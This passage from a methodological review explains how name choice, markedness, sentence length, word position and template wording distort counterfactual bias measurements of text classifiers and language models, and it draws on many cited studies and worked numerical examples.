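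Kohankhaki and colleagues then prompted six models to label the Amazon sentences without any training on sentiment. The estimates were noisier, but both White and African American sentences tended to get too many negative labels and too few positive ones.

### Is markedness the cause?

Kohankhaki and colleagues propose markedness as a possible explanation for the gaps. If phrases like "White cartoonist" are rare in the text that models learn from, the models may make more mistakes on templates containing them. The gaps would then reflect the templates more than how the models treat White people.

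The prompting results suggest that the pattern does not come from the sentiment training. They fit the markedness hypothesis, but they would also fit any other association in the models' original training text. Two further tests, on gender and sexuality, give better evidence for the hypothesis, because sentences with male and heterosexual terms, which also describe groups that usually go unstated, showed similar gaps. An earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2024), also lists related findings by other teams, including that GPT-3 produced text with a more negative tone about people described as White than about most other groups.

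However, unfamiliar wording would explain why a model makes more mistakes, but not why most of them are unfavourable. Markedness also can't explain why African American sentences had similar gaps, since writers often mention that someone is Black. Those gaps might have a different cause, such as prejudice in the training text.

Another possibility is that writers who do mention that someone is White are often writing about racism or racial conflict, so models learn a negative association with the word. In the toxicity data from the previous section, the estimated effect of "white" on the toxic label was almost 10 percentage points. This explanation also relies on the fact that writers usually leave "White" unstated, but here the models would have learned a real pattern in how people use the word.

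Some Amazon sentences may also be asymmetric pairs. "It was a splendid show of White heritage" might remind a reader of white nationalism, so a model that doesn't treat it as simply positive may be classifying it correctly. The job descriptions in NS-Prompts avoid this problem, and on them most models did not label sentences about White people negative more often than average. Judging by the sentence counts, only one adjective seems to have represented White people, compared with two for African Americans and three for American Indians. The results may therefore reflect how models handle the word "White" more than how they handle the group.

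A direct test would require training a language model from scratch on text that mentions everyone's race equally often, which Kohankhaki and colleagues consider too expensive for now. They suggest comparing "a CEO" with "a White CEO" instead. This would show the effect of adding "White", although "a CEO" does not refer only to White people.

The problem may also be smaller in newer models. The average difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of wrongly negative labels was 21 percentage points in the larger Llama 2 model and 2 points in Llama 3. Where it exists, the problem could hide bias. If the word "White" lowers a score for reasons unrelated to prejudice, swapping it for "Black" will make a model look fairer to Black people than it is.

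### Choosing names and race words

The most direct remedy is to match names on the unwanted properties. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), an experiment with fictitious résumés, used names of similar popularity among people born between 1994 and 1996. This keeps popularity and apparent age roughly equal, but not class. A test of a language model should also use names with the same number of tokens, which the researcher has to check for each tokenizer. Matching on frequency in the training text is harder because companies rarely publish that text.

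Strict matching can leave very few names. An and Rudinger wanted 30 names per group, but found only eight names for Hispanic women and twelve for Black women that were single tokens in RoBERTa and GPT-2. These names are unusual for their groups, so results based on them may not apply to more typical names.

Using many names per group reduces the influence of any single name. *Discrimination in the Venture Capital Industry* (2020) used 50 names for each combination of race and gender. But a longer list doesn't remove the effect of a property that most names in a group share. If most of the Black names suggest a poorer family, adding more such names only gives a more precise estimate of the combined effect of race and class.

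Tonneau and colleagues compared three lists of 200 names that hardly overlapped. For each prompt, they measured how adding a name changed the model's advice, and these changes had a correlation of about 0.99 between lists. The correlation between Black and White names was also about 0.99, so much of the agreement between lists may reflect how models respond when a prompt includes any name at all. The agreement may therefore not be strong evidence that the choice of list hardly matters.

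Researchers can also ask people what a name suggests. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names, and ratings of 26 social and personal traits for 336 of them. Researchers can use these ratings to choose Black and White names that suggest a similar social class. The venture capital experiment kept only names that more than 90% of its raters classified correctly. It also used common first names to signal gender and surnames to signal race, which avoids the class associations of distinctively Black first names.

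A model may not infer the race that human raters associate with a name. When Tonneau and colleagues asked models to guess the user's race, with "unknown" as an option, Llama 3.1 recognised users with Black names as Black only 5% to 11% of the time, depending on the list of names, and GPT-5.2 did so 9% to 36% of the time. Both models were right 99% of the time when the prompt stated that the user was Black. By contrast, every model in *Fairness Is Not Enough* classified the names as intended, perhaps because that study also used surnames. If a model doesn't recognise the group, a small effect of the name is weak evidence of how the model would treat someone whose race it did recognise. But a model's guess is an imperfect check too. A third model, OLMo 2, never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet the dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other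 two models' advice.

The remaining option is to test names and explicit labels side by side. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), most models showed less net bias when a name signalled the group than when a label stated it. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found more bias when the prompt labelled someone a dialect speaker than when it included the person's text in dialect.

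If a name and a label have similar effects, neither the name's tokens and class associations nor the label's unusual wording is likely to explain both. If the effects differ, the comparison doesn't show which is closer to the truth, because the name may be too weak a signal or the label may trigger more cautious output. Tonneau and colleagues compared the direction of each signal's effect with the direction most signals gave for the same model and topic. The two disagreed in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. They recommend reporting each signal's result separately instead of averaging the results.

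## How do sentence length and word position distort the estimate?

Sentence length and the position of the identity term are almost the same in both texts of a counterfactual pair, so they can modify the effect of a swap but not confound it. They become confounders when a researcher compares terms that appear in different sentences. They can also confound the estimate when a tokenizer splits the two terms into different numbers of tokens, because the swap then changes the input's length.

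### Why a word counts for less in a longer sentence

The effect of length is easiest to see in a simple classifier that represents each word as a list of numbers, averages these lists over the sentence, and multiplies the average by a set of learned weights. For a sentence of n words with word vectors $v_1$ to $v_n$, weights w and a constant c,

$$\text{logit}(x) = c + w \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} v_k$$

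When term b replaces term a, every other word stays the same and cancels out:

$$\text{logit}(x^b) - \text{logit}(x^a) = \frac{w \cdot (v_b - v_a)}{n}$$

A word's total weight is w·v. In a sentence of n words, each word adds 1/n of its total weight to the logit, so a word has less effect in a longer sentence. If b has a total weight of 4 and a has 2, replacing a with b raises the logit by 0.4 in a five-word sentence and by 0.1 in a 20-word sentence. For the same classifier and terms, a test built from five-word templates would therefore measure four times the effect of a test built from 20-word comments.

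This kind of dilution can't create an effect between two terms of equal weight or reverse an existing effect unless the terms appear in different sentences. Suppose terms A and B each have a total weight of 4, so the classifier treats them identically, but people use A mostly in short sentences and B mostly in long ones. The table shows the average amount each term adds to the logit.

| Where the terms appear | Term A | Term B | False difference |
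|---|---|---|---|
| A only in 5-word sentences, B only in 20-word sentences | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| A 80% in 5-word sentences, B 80% in 20-word sentences | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Both terms half in 5-word and half in 20-word sentences | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The last row removes the false difference by giving both terms a common length distribution. With real comments, a researcher can get the same result by averaging within each length group first and then weighting the groups equally for both terms:

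$$\text{adjusted difference} = \sum_{\ell} q_\ell\,\big(\bar f_B(\ell) - \bar f_A(\ell)\big)$$

Here $\bar f_A(\ell)$ is the average output for comments of length $\ell$ that contain A, and $q_\ell$ is the share of the common distribution at that length. The adjustment works for the second row of the table, where each term occurs at both lengths, but fails for the first row, because no 20-word sentence contains A. Even when the lengths overlap well, it corrects only for length, while a swap test also holds topic and tone constant.

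A name that takes up several tokens moves the logit (leaving out c) toward zero, because the sentence's total weight is divided by more tokens. Suppose two names both have a total weight of 4, but one is a single token and the other is three. In a sentence whose four other tokens have a combined weight of 6, the logit is 10/5 = 2.0 with the short name and 10/7 ≈ 1.4 with the long one. If the other tokens have a combined weight of −14, the logits are −2.0 and about −1.4. The longer name therefore lowers the score of a hostile sentence and raises the score of a friendly one, even though the classifier has learned the same total weight for both names.

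Some classifiers add up word weights instead of averaging them, so a swap changes the logit by the same amount however long the sentence is.

### Do longer sentences dilute words in transformers?

BERT and most current language models are transformers, which also average information over the words of a text. But the weights in the average depend on the words, so an identity term can have a large influence even in a long comment. Whether a longer comment dilutes that influence therefore has to be tested.

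Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) provide indirect evidence in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*. They divided a sentence into non-overlapping parts and replaced one part at a time with alternatives that were plausible under a language model. For each part, they recorded the variance of the resulting predictions, which were scored from −1 to 1. A sentence's block sensitivity is the largest sum of these variances that any division gives. In four text classification tasks, including film review sentiment, the block sensitivity of a RoBERTa classifier rose sharply with length among very short sentences and then levelled off.

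Block sensitivity limits the effect of a single swap because, by definition, it is at least as large as the sum of the variances from replacing each word on its own. If it levels off at 2 as sentences get longer, for instance, the average variance per word is at most 0.2 in a ten-word sentence and 0.05 in a 40-word one, so the average word must matter less in long sentences. An identity term may not behave like the average word, though. The replacements in this experiment were also chosen to fit the context, and a longer context restricts that choice more tightly.

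The length of a sentence may also matter less than its content. In a study of 445 sentences from film reviews, Hahn and colleagues found that how much a sentence mixed positive and negative phrases predicted its block sensitivity, and that length did not significantly predict it once they accounted for this mixing. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", replacing one of the adjectives with each of ten plausible alternatives never changed the prediction, because the other adjectives still made the sentence positive. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", four of ten replacements for "funny" made the prediction negative. So a swap may have a smaller effect in a long comment with plenty of other evidence about the label than in an equally long comment that is ambiguous.

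For the same reason, identity terms probably have the most influence in short texts, including the texts of up to ten tokens that Garg and colleagues tested.

### Length and toxicity in Wikipedia comments

A classifier can also learn that length itself predicts the label. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this while trying to repair a toxicity classifier. The classifier was a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short runs of words, and they had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia editors' discussion pages. The network gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

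To find the cause, they counted how often 51 identity terms appeared in the training data. "Gay" was in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the rate in the training data was similar, roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. By the same calculation, the figure is about 38% for "homosexual", 12% for "white" and 11% for "black". The figures for "white" and "black" are close to the overall rate.

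Dixon and colleagues also plotted the share of toxic comments at each length for several terms. Toxic comments tended to be shorter, and the network was sensitive to length. They therefore added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most affected terms, choosing enough in each length range to bring the proportion of toxic examples into line with the rest of the data. They assumed that encyclopedia text is not toxic, and 99.5% of the 1,000 passages they checked were non-toxic.

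An invented example shows why the added passages had to match on length. Suppose that 60 of 100 short comments containing a term are toxic, and the target is 10%. Adding 500 harmless short passages would lower the rate to 10%. Adding 500 harmless long passages would also lower the term's overall rate to 10%, but 60% of the short texts containing it would still be toxic. A network that uses length could then learn that the term is harmless in long texts and a sign of toxicity in short ones, and a swap test on long comments would not detect the problem.

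To test the repair, Dixon and colleagues created 77,000 examples by filling toxic and non-toxic templates with identity terms. Every term went into the same templates, so length could not confound the comparison between terms. The repair reduced the differences between terms in the rate of false alarms by 29%. In a control model trained with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles instead, these differences rose by 5%. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed.

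This is good evidence that adding harmless examples of the affected terms helps. It is weaker evidence about length, because no model was trained on added examples of the same terms without matching on length. Dixon and colleagues say they found balancing by length "especially important", but give no figures for the difference it made.

### How strongly classifiers can rely on length

Later experiments deliberately made length a misleading clue. In *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2023) trained RoBERTa to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, using only positive reviews of up to 127 tokens and negative reviews longer than that. The model classified every test review correctly when the test set followed the same rule, and every one incorrectly when the rule was reversed.

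Real classes usually overlap in length, so the experiments also included training data with less extreme length differences. The table shows accuracy on the Yelp reviews for different amounts of overlap between the two length distributions in the training data.

| Overlap in training | All test reviews | Lengths follow the training pattern | Lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% (original data) | 98% | 98% | 97% |
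| 80% | 94% | 99% | 89% |
| 50% | 75% | 99% | 43% |
| 25% | 64% | 100% | 19% |
| 0% | 56% | 100% | 0% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, but the pattern is regular and was much the same for Amazon reviews. The original data caused no visible problem. Baillargeon and Lamontagne also prevented the problem by discarding reviews whose lengths occurred in only one class. With 25% overlap, this raised accuracy on all test reviews from 64.5% to 97.5%, despite leaving much less training data.

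In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on averaged word representations from DistilBERT, without retraining DistilBERT itself. The first task was to tell romance films from thrillers by their plot descriptions. In the training data, 70% to 90% of the examples were long romances or short thrillers. The classifier was right 79% of the time on new examples with the same pattern, but only 21% of the time on short romances and long thrillers. In a second task, sorting news articles into four topics, accuracy fell less when the pattern was reversed, from 93% to 76%. A training method that penalises clues whose usefulness varies between parts of the data raised accuracy on the reversed pattern to 70% for film genres and 84% for news. It lowered accuracy on the original pattern by 8 percentage points for film genres and 4.5 for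 news.

The classifiers relied more on length when the labels were less reliable. In Grunenwald and colleagues' tuning runs, accuracy on reversed film descriptions was 54% with the original labels and 13% with a label-noise rate of 25%. This could matter for toxicity data, since annotators often disagree about which comments are toxic.

A model can even learn a length bias from the examples in its prompt. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) gave language models a few labeled examples, with short texts for one label and long texts for the other. On tasks that included judging whether two sentences have the same meaning, the models became less accurate on texts whose length didn't match the examples for their label. About eight examples were generally enough to produce the effect, and the average lengths could differ by as little as about three tokens.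 The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently, although Schoch and Ji found no consistent trend with size within one model family. Anyone prompting a model to detect toxicity should still avoid giving it only short examples of abuse.

A learned link between length and label distorts swap tests differently from dilution. Both texts in a pair have the same length, so a fixed bonus for short comments cancels out when their logits are subtracted. It still affects the difference in scores, because the same change in logits moves a score less when the comment's length has already pushed it towards 0 or 1. A useless classifier that used only length would have a substitution effect of zero for every term.

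When the compared texts differ in length, an effect of length on the score can be mistaken for bias. In the hiring audit *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), the languages, activities and hobbies on a résumé signal demographic groups, and these vary in length. To check whether length could explain its results, the study correlated résumé length with the outcome. The correlation averaged −0.02 for winning a direct comparison and −0.11 for the score. These are small, but the first figure averages over models whose correlations ranged from −0.20 to +0.12. A simple correlation can also miss an effect of length if the groups with longer résumés do better for some other reason. Comparing groups among résumés of similar length would be a stronger check. Another résumé audit, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), found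 that document length did affect which résumés its models selected.

### Does it matter where the term appears?

Word order makes no difference to a classifier that averages word vectors, but transformers also receive each token's position. Most of the evidence that transformers give early text more weight comes from tasks related to classification, and none of the following studies swapped identity terms.

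The closest evidence concerns text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent whole texts and can serve as input to a classifier. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted irrelevant text into documents and measured how much each document's embedding changed. Text inserted at the beginning reduced similarity to the original embedding by up to 12.3% more than text inserted at the end. They suggest this happens because software cuts off the ends of overlong texts during training, so models are trained on more tokens in early positions.

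Early text may also get more weight because writers put important information first. In *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025), one OpenAI model's embedding of a whole text had a similarity of 0.87 with its opening, 0.75 with its middle and 0.73 with its end. But an opening that summarises the text should resemble it most. To separate position from content, Lee and colleagues shuffled the sentences of each document and estimated how much each sentence contributed to the embedding. Earlier sentences still contributed more, although the correlation between position and contribution was weak (−0.08 to −0.13).

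Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, separated the two more directly in a system that finds the image described by a caption. They masked all but one segment of the caption and moved that segment to different places. The system ranked the right image first 58% of the time when the caption's first segment was at the front, but 28% of the time when it was at the end. When they retrained the system on captions with their sentences shuffled, the 28% figure rose to 38%, so the usual order of information in captions explains only part of the difference.

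Position can also affect how a model labels a name. Ben Amor, Granitzer and Mitrovic (2023), in *Technical Report*, trained models to label individual words, for example as the name of a person or an organisation. BERT correctly labeled "Bitar" as a person in a short text, but as an organisation when another sentence came before it. To test this effect, they repeated each sentence up to ten times in a row and compared the labels for each copy. BERT's F1 score on news text fell from 0.907 for the original sentences to 0.884 for the tenth copy. More than half of the personal names in the training data were among the first five words, so the model was trained on fewer names in later positions.

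Early text does not always have an advantage. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025) found across five languages that position effects depended mainly on the model and somewhat on the language. Newer models may also have smaller effects. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to each of the four places in multiple-choice questions. When the models answered directly, accuracy varied between places by 15 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 4 points for GPT-5.2. It varied very little in models that write out long reasoning first. These results concern the order of whole answers, so they don't establish that an identity term has the same effect at the beginning and the end of a comment.

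Position is probably a bigger concern for long comments than for ten-word templates, where the term can't move far. Even in short templates, though, it can confound comparisons between different kinds of terms. Names often come first in a sentence because they are its subject, while words like "Black" often come later. If names and race words have different average effects, part of the difference may be due to position. A single pair can have the same problem if its two terms need different grammar, as in "Asian people" and "people from Asia".

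### Checking a test for length and position

The first check is to plot the change for each pair, $d_i$, against sentence length and again against the position of the slot. With thousands of pairs, patterns are easier to see in averages for groups of similar length. Schoch and Ji used six groups of equal size. For logits, multiplying each change by the number of words quickly tests for dilution. In the earlier example, the changes were 0.4 in five words and 0.1 in 20, so both products are 2 and a plot of the products against length would be flat.

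A regression can separate length from position. For sentence i and name pair j,

$$d_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1(\ell_i - \bar\ell) + \beta_2(p_i - \bar p) + e_{ij}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the logarithm of the number of words and $p_i$ is the relative position of the slot, from 0 for the first word to 1 for the last. Relative position works better than counting words from the start, because only a long sentence can have a slot at word 15. The bars mark averages, so $\beta_0$ is the substitution effect for a sentence of average log length with the slot in the average position. $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ measure how the effect varies with length and position. If the two terms have different numbers of tokens, that difference belongs in the regression too.

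Running the regression again with the size of each change, $|d_{ij}|$, catches cases where short sentences have larger changes in both directions. Comparing the results for scores and logits also helps, because a pattern that appears only in scores may mean that the scores of longer comments are closer to 0 or 1.

Standard errors should be clustered by template, and also by name pair if the same names appear in several templates. All pairs from one template have nearly the same length and slot position, so putting 200 name pairs into a template provides 200 estimates of the names' effect but only one observation about length. The Equity Evaluation Corpus has eleven templates, which is too few to say much about either property. Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when there are few clusters, so this analysis needs dozens of templates or, better, a large set of real comments.

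Even a clear pattern in the regression doesn't prove that length or position is responsible, since long sentences differ from short ones in other ways. A researcher can test the effect of position by moving the same phrase from the front of a sentence to the end and swapping the term in both versions. The scores in this example are invented.

| Sentence | Emily | Lakisha | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
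| According to [name], the vote was unfair. | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| The vote was unfair, according to [name]. | 0.26 | 0.30 | +0.04 |

Both versions have the same words, so length can't explain the difference between them. Swapping the names changes the score by 0.06 less when the phrase is at the end. This comparison is more relevant than the change in one name's score, because moving the phrase can alter a score for reasons unrelated to the name, as it does here for Emily. Moving a phrase also changes the emphasis slightly, so the experiment needs many different sentences. For long comments, a researcher can move the whole sentence that contains the term and leave the others in their original order.

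Length is harder to isolate, because adding words also adds content. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of software that detects machine-written Russian text, shortening texts by 24% changed 4 of 464 decisions, while lengthening them by 25% changed 109. The researchers first attributed this to the change in volume, but withdrew the explanation because two changes of similar size had such different results. Lengthening also made the similarity between neighbouring sentences vary much more, while shortening did not. A researcher who pads a sentence to test for dilution should therefore try several kinds of neutral padding and check that they all produce the same pattern.

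If the effect depends on length, the overall average should reflect the mix of lengths that the classifier will handle. In the example with changes of 0.4 and 0.1 logits, the average effect would be 0.13 logits on a website where 10% of comments have five words and 90% have 20. A test that used only five-word templates would overstate it by a factor of about three.

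## How do recurring sentence patterns distort the estimate?

The same name swap can have very different effects in two sentences of the same length. Kong's audit of a search model measured how much changing the name in a profile shifted the contributions of query words to the match score. The shift for words like "who" and "is" was 2.07 times as large as the shift for words like "doctor" when the profile began "Having worked internationally, [name]", but 0.84 times as large when it began "[Name]'s career spans".

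Like length, a sentence pattern is normally an effect modifier, but it becomes a confounder if the wording changes along with the group. This can happen by accident. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 9,450 prompts into 1,890 groups of five that should have differed only in race. After removing the race words and correcting the articles, it found other wording differences in 91% of the groups. Comparing average scores for two races across such prompts partly compares different wordings.

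### Thousands of pairs from a dozen templates

Pairs that share a template are not independent. How much this matters depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation that comes from differences between templates. If every template supplies m pairs, then n pairs are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Who Gets Named* (2026), an audit of which individuals language models mention in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The intraclass correlation was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones.

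With fewer templates, the loss is much greater. If 2,400 pairs came from twelve templates and ρ were again 0.258, they would be worth about 46 independent pairs. Adding names would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, which is 47 here.

Kong's 55,440 swaps came from 14 templates. On average, words like "who" responded 1.44 times as strongly as words like "doctor". When Kong resampled combinations of name pair and profession, the 95% interval ran from 1.42 to 1.47. Resampling whole templates gave an interval of 1.28 to 1.61, more than six times as wide.

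A template with far more sentences than the others can also dominate an average. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) used a toxicity test with about 75,700 sentences, of which 72,000 came from the template "[Name] is a [adjective] [identity]". The bias measure adds up how far each identity term's false positive rate is from the overall rate. It was 7.69 for the whole test, close to the 7.52 for that template alone, even though it was 19.2 for "You are a [adjective] [identity]".

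### Rewording the templates

Seshadri and colleagues tested whether such results survive a change of wording. They took templates from published bias tests and changed verb tenses or punctuation, switched between active and passive voice, replaced words with synonyms, or added phrases that left the main content alone. A small group of specialists reviewed the new versions, and a majority vote decided which to keep. The team then ran the original and reworded templates on RoBERTa, trained separately for three of the four tasks:

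- In sentiment analysis, the original templates came from the Equity Evaluation Corpus.
- In toxicity detection, they came from a newer version of Dixon and colleagues' test.
- In natural language inference, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The test pairs sentences like "The doctor bought a bagel" and "The man bought a bagel", for which the right answer is always "neutral". About two million such pairs came from a single template.
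- In masked language modeling, it fills in a missing word. The test checks whether traits such as "brave" go more with male or female words.

| Task | Original templates | Rewordings | Measure | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 7 | 40 | Templates with a significant gender difference | 6 of 7 | 29 of 40 |
| Toxicity | 5 | 43 | Summed differences in false positive rate | 7.69 | 5.78 |
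| Toxicity | 5 | 43 | Summed differences in false negative rate | 1.22 | 2.77 |
| Inference | 1 | 3 | Probability of "neutral", women minus men | −0.037 | +0.007 |
| Missing word | 1 | 4 | Negative traits that go more with men | 21% | 55% |

Seshadri and colleagues summarise these results as changes in bias ranging from an 81% reduction to a 162% increase. The 81% is the fall in the size of the inference gap, from 0.037 to 0.007, but the gap also changed direction. Results varied so much between individual rewordings (a standard deviation of 0.058) that the small average must come largely from opposite effects cancelling, and it does not mean the bias had gone away. Putting the sentences in the passive voice, for example, changed the gender gap in the share of "neutral" predictions from −0.114 to +0.175.

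The share of negative traits that the model linked more strongly with men rose by 162%, which brought the average result closer to an even split of 50%. The results for individual wordings are more worrying. The share was 71% when "was" replaced "is", and 3% with "can be described as".

The toxicity result depends mostly on one very large template. The false negative measure rose by 127%, but it would have risen by 41% if all five templates had counted equally.

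The sentiment results were steadier. Thirteen of the 40 rewordings led to a different conclusion from the original template, but only one reversed the direction of the effect. The other twelve changed only whether the effect was significant, which can happen when the effect changes very slightly.

Some of the new wordings also changed the meaning, so a model could reasonably respond to them differently. "Is prone to being" suits faults better than virtues, and one version turned "[person] feels [emotion]" into a statement about the person's situation. A different response to the passive voice is harder to justify, because "a doctor bought a bagel" and "a bagel was bought by a doctor" mean the same thing.

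Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) independently found much the same with other models in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. Negating the verbs in the inference test ("did not buy") leaves the correct answer neutral, but it reduced one model's measured bias from 41.64 to 13.40 and changed its rank against another model. Using different samples of occupations in the same sentences also changed how some models ranked, so the estimate depends on the words inserted into a sentence pattern as well as on the pattern itself.

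### Is the problem smaller in newer models?

In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes. They worded the question in five equivalent ways, and the answer changed at least once in 17% of the 1,600 model-statement pairs. Some of this variation is random. In a smaller comparison, answers varied in 10.5% of cases across three wordings and in 6.3% across three repeats of the same wording.

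Rewording often changes the size of a measured bias more than its direction. In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a test of stereotypes in question answering, GPT-4.1-mini's bias score in English ranged from 0.26 to 0.48 over three wordings. All the models' scores stayed positive, but in Bangla one model went from the least biased of three to the most biased. The direction can change too. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), which scored stereotypes with five models that rate chatbot answers, a new template reversed the sign of the overall score for two of the models.

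Some results hardly change when the prompt is reworded. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked models to rate the intelligence of people in different places. When the prompt named the place, one model gave lower ratings to places with higher infant mortality, and the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.90 under every wording. For another model, GPT-6 Luna, rewording mainly changed how often it refused. In one setting, reversing the rating scale raised refusals from 10% to 61%, so an average over the remaining answers would cover a different set of places.

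### The same word in mild and hostile sentences

A template also fixes how toxic the sentence is before anyone adds an identity term. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) studied how this baseline changes a term's effect in the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. The API scored "You are a Tamilian!" at 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" at 0.17.

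The researchers first searched 73 million tweets from seven countries, including India, Nigeria and Mexico, for words that were unusually common in tweets the classifier rated as toxic. They found several hundred words for most countries, but a word may be common in toxic tweets simply because people often attack the group it names. To find out which words themselves affected the score, the researchers wrote 33 templates containing the word "person". The templates' scores ranged from 0.05 for "The person is there" to 0.89 for "Person sucks". They replaced "person" with each noun or name on the list, recorded the 33 new scores, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the words into four groups with similar scores.

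Strong insults raised every template to a high score. Words like "muslim", "feminist" and "indian" mainly raised the scores of templates in the middle of the range. A third group, which included some slurs specific to one country, raised the scores of mild templates and had little effect on hostile ones. A fourth group, which included both harmless words and local insults that the classifier apparently did not recognise, had little effect on any template.

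People from six of the countries then rated how offensive the words were. Indian raters found the group containing "muslim" and "feminist" no more offensive than the group that barely affected the score, which suggests that the classifier's response to those words was an error. Nigerian raters found the corresponding group more offensive, so a larger effect on the score does not always indicate an error.

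Ghosh and colleagues treat a peak in the middle as a sign of unwanted bias, but the probability scale alone could produce one. If a word adds 1 to the logit of every sentence, it raises "The person is there" from 0.05 to 0.13, "I really dislike person" from 0.45 to 0.69, and "Person sucks" from 0.89 to 0.96. A word that adds 5 would raise even the mildest of these to 0.89, much as the strong insults did. Comparing the scores as logits, as for sentence length, would distinguish the two explanations.

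The average change in score depends on the mix of templates. Ten of the 33 templates score below 0.12, and 18 score between 0.25 and 0.75. A word that adds 1 to every logit would raise the score by an average of about 0.11 in the first set and 0.22 in the second.

### Can a model learn from grammar alone?

Many templates can also share a grammatical pattern, which software can describe by tagging each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class", which have the same sequence of tags but almost no words in common.

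Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether language models learn to associate such sequences with subject areas. They took facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works, and wrote the facts in each area with that area's own tag sequence. They kept the wording vague, as in "[subject] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [object]", so that it gave no hint of the subject area. They trained three sizes of OLMo 2 on 21,606 of these examples, then had each model complete facts, such as which country Paris is in.

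The test used five kinds of wording: the exact wording from training, three versions that kept the tag sequence but used synonyms, antonyms or random words, and a paraphrase with the same meaning but a different sequence. Each kind appeared once with the sequence from the fact's own subject area and once with a sequence from another area. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the fact's own area first.

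| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

Putting a fact into another area's wording cut the models' accuracy by about half, and larger models did no better. The models were also almost as accurate with antonyms as with synonyms, so their answers depended little on the sentence's claim about the two names.

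In the row for random words, accuracy collapsed even though the prompts had the right tag sequence, which counts against a purely grammatical explanation. The models must have relied partly on the words themselves, or on some property of fluent sentences that scrambled ones lack.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the problem in finished models, using two standard classification tasks. They counted a prompt as familiar to a model if the model answered correctly with the exact wording. When synonyms were substituted, GPT-4o classified the sentiment of tweets correctly 69% of the time with familiar prompts and 36% with the others. OLMo 2 scored 85% and 48%, and Llama 4 Maverick showed no difference. But because the method sorts prompts by whether the model got them right, it would produce a gap for any model that is sensitive to wording, whatever the reason. Of these models, only OLMo 2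 was known to have trained on the tasks.

None of these experiments swapped identity terms. The same mechanism could distort a bias test only if the training data linked a tag sequence with a label, as it might if "You are a [adjective] [noun]" appeared mostly in insults, and the model used that link. Even then, a fixed increase in score for the pattern would cancel out, as a fixed increase for short comments would. The pattern's effect would have to depend on the identity term, for example if "You are a" made the model more likely to predict an insult only before the names of certain groups.

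As with length, a fixed bonus for a sentence pattern could still distort differences between scores near 0 or 1, and comparisons between terms that appear in different patterns. It could also distort the estimate if the swap changed the grammar, as when "gay people" becomes "lesbians".

### Finding a pattern that drives the average

A researcher can look for a dominant pattern by replacing every identity term with the same placeholder, tagging the words, and counting the recurring sequences of tags. The placeholder ensures that the tagging software treats both texts in a pair alike. Shaib and colleagues looked for sequences of four to eight tags and kept the 100 most common, using a free software package called diversity. A long text is more likely to contain any given sequence, so comparisons between long and short texts should count sequences per word.

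The researcher then calculates the substitution effect for each pattern and recalculates the overall average, leaving out one pattern at a time. In this invented example, each of the four templates has a different pattern, and the numbers are changes in a toxicity score.

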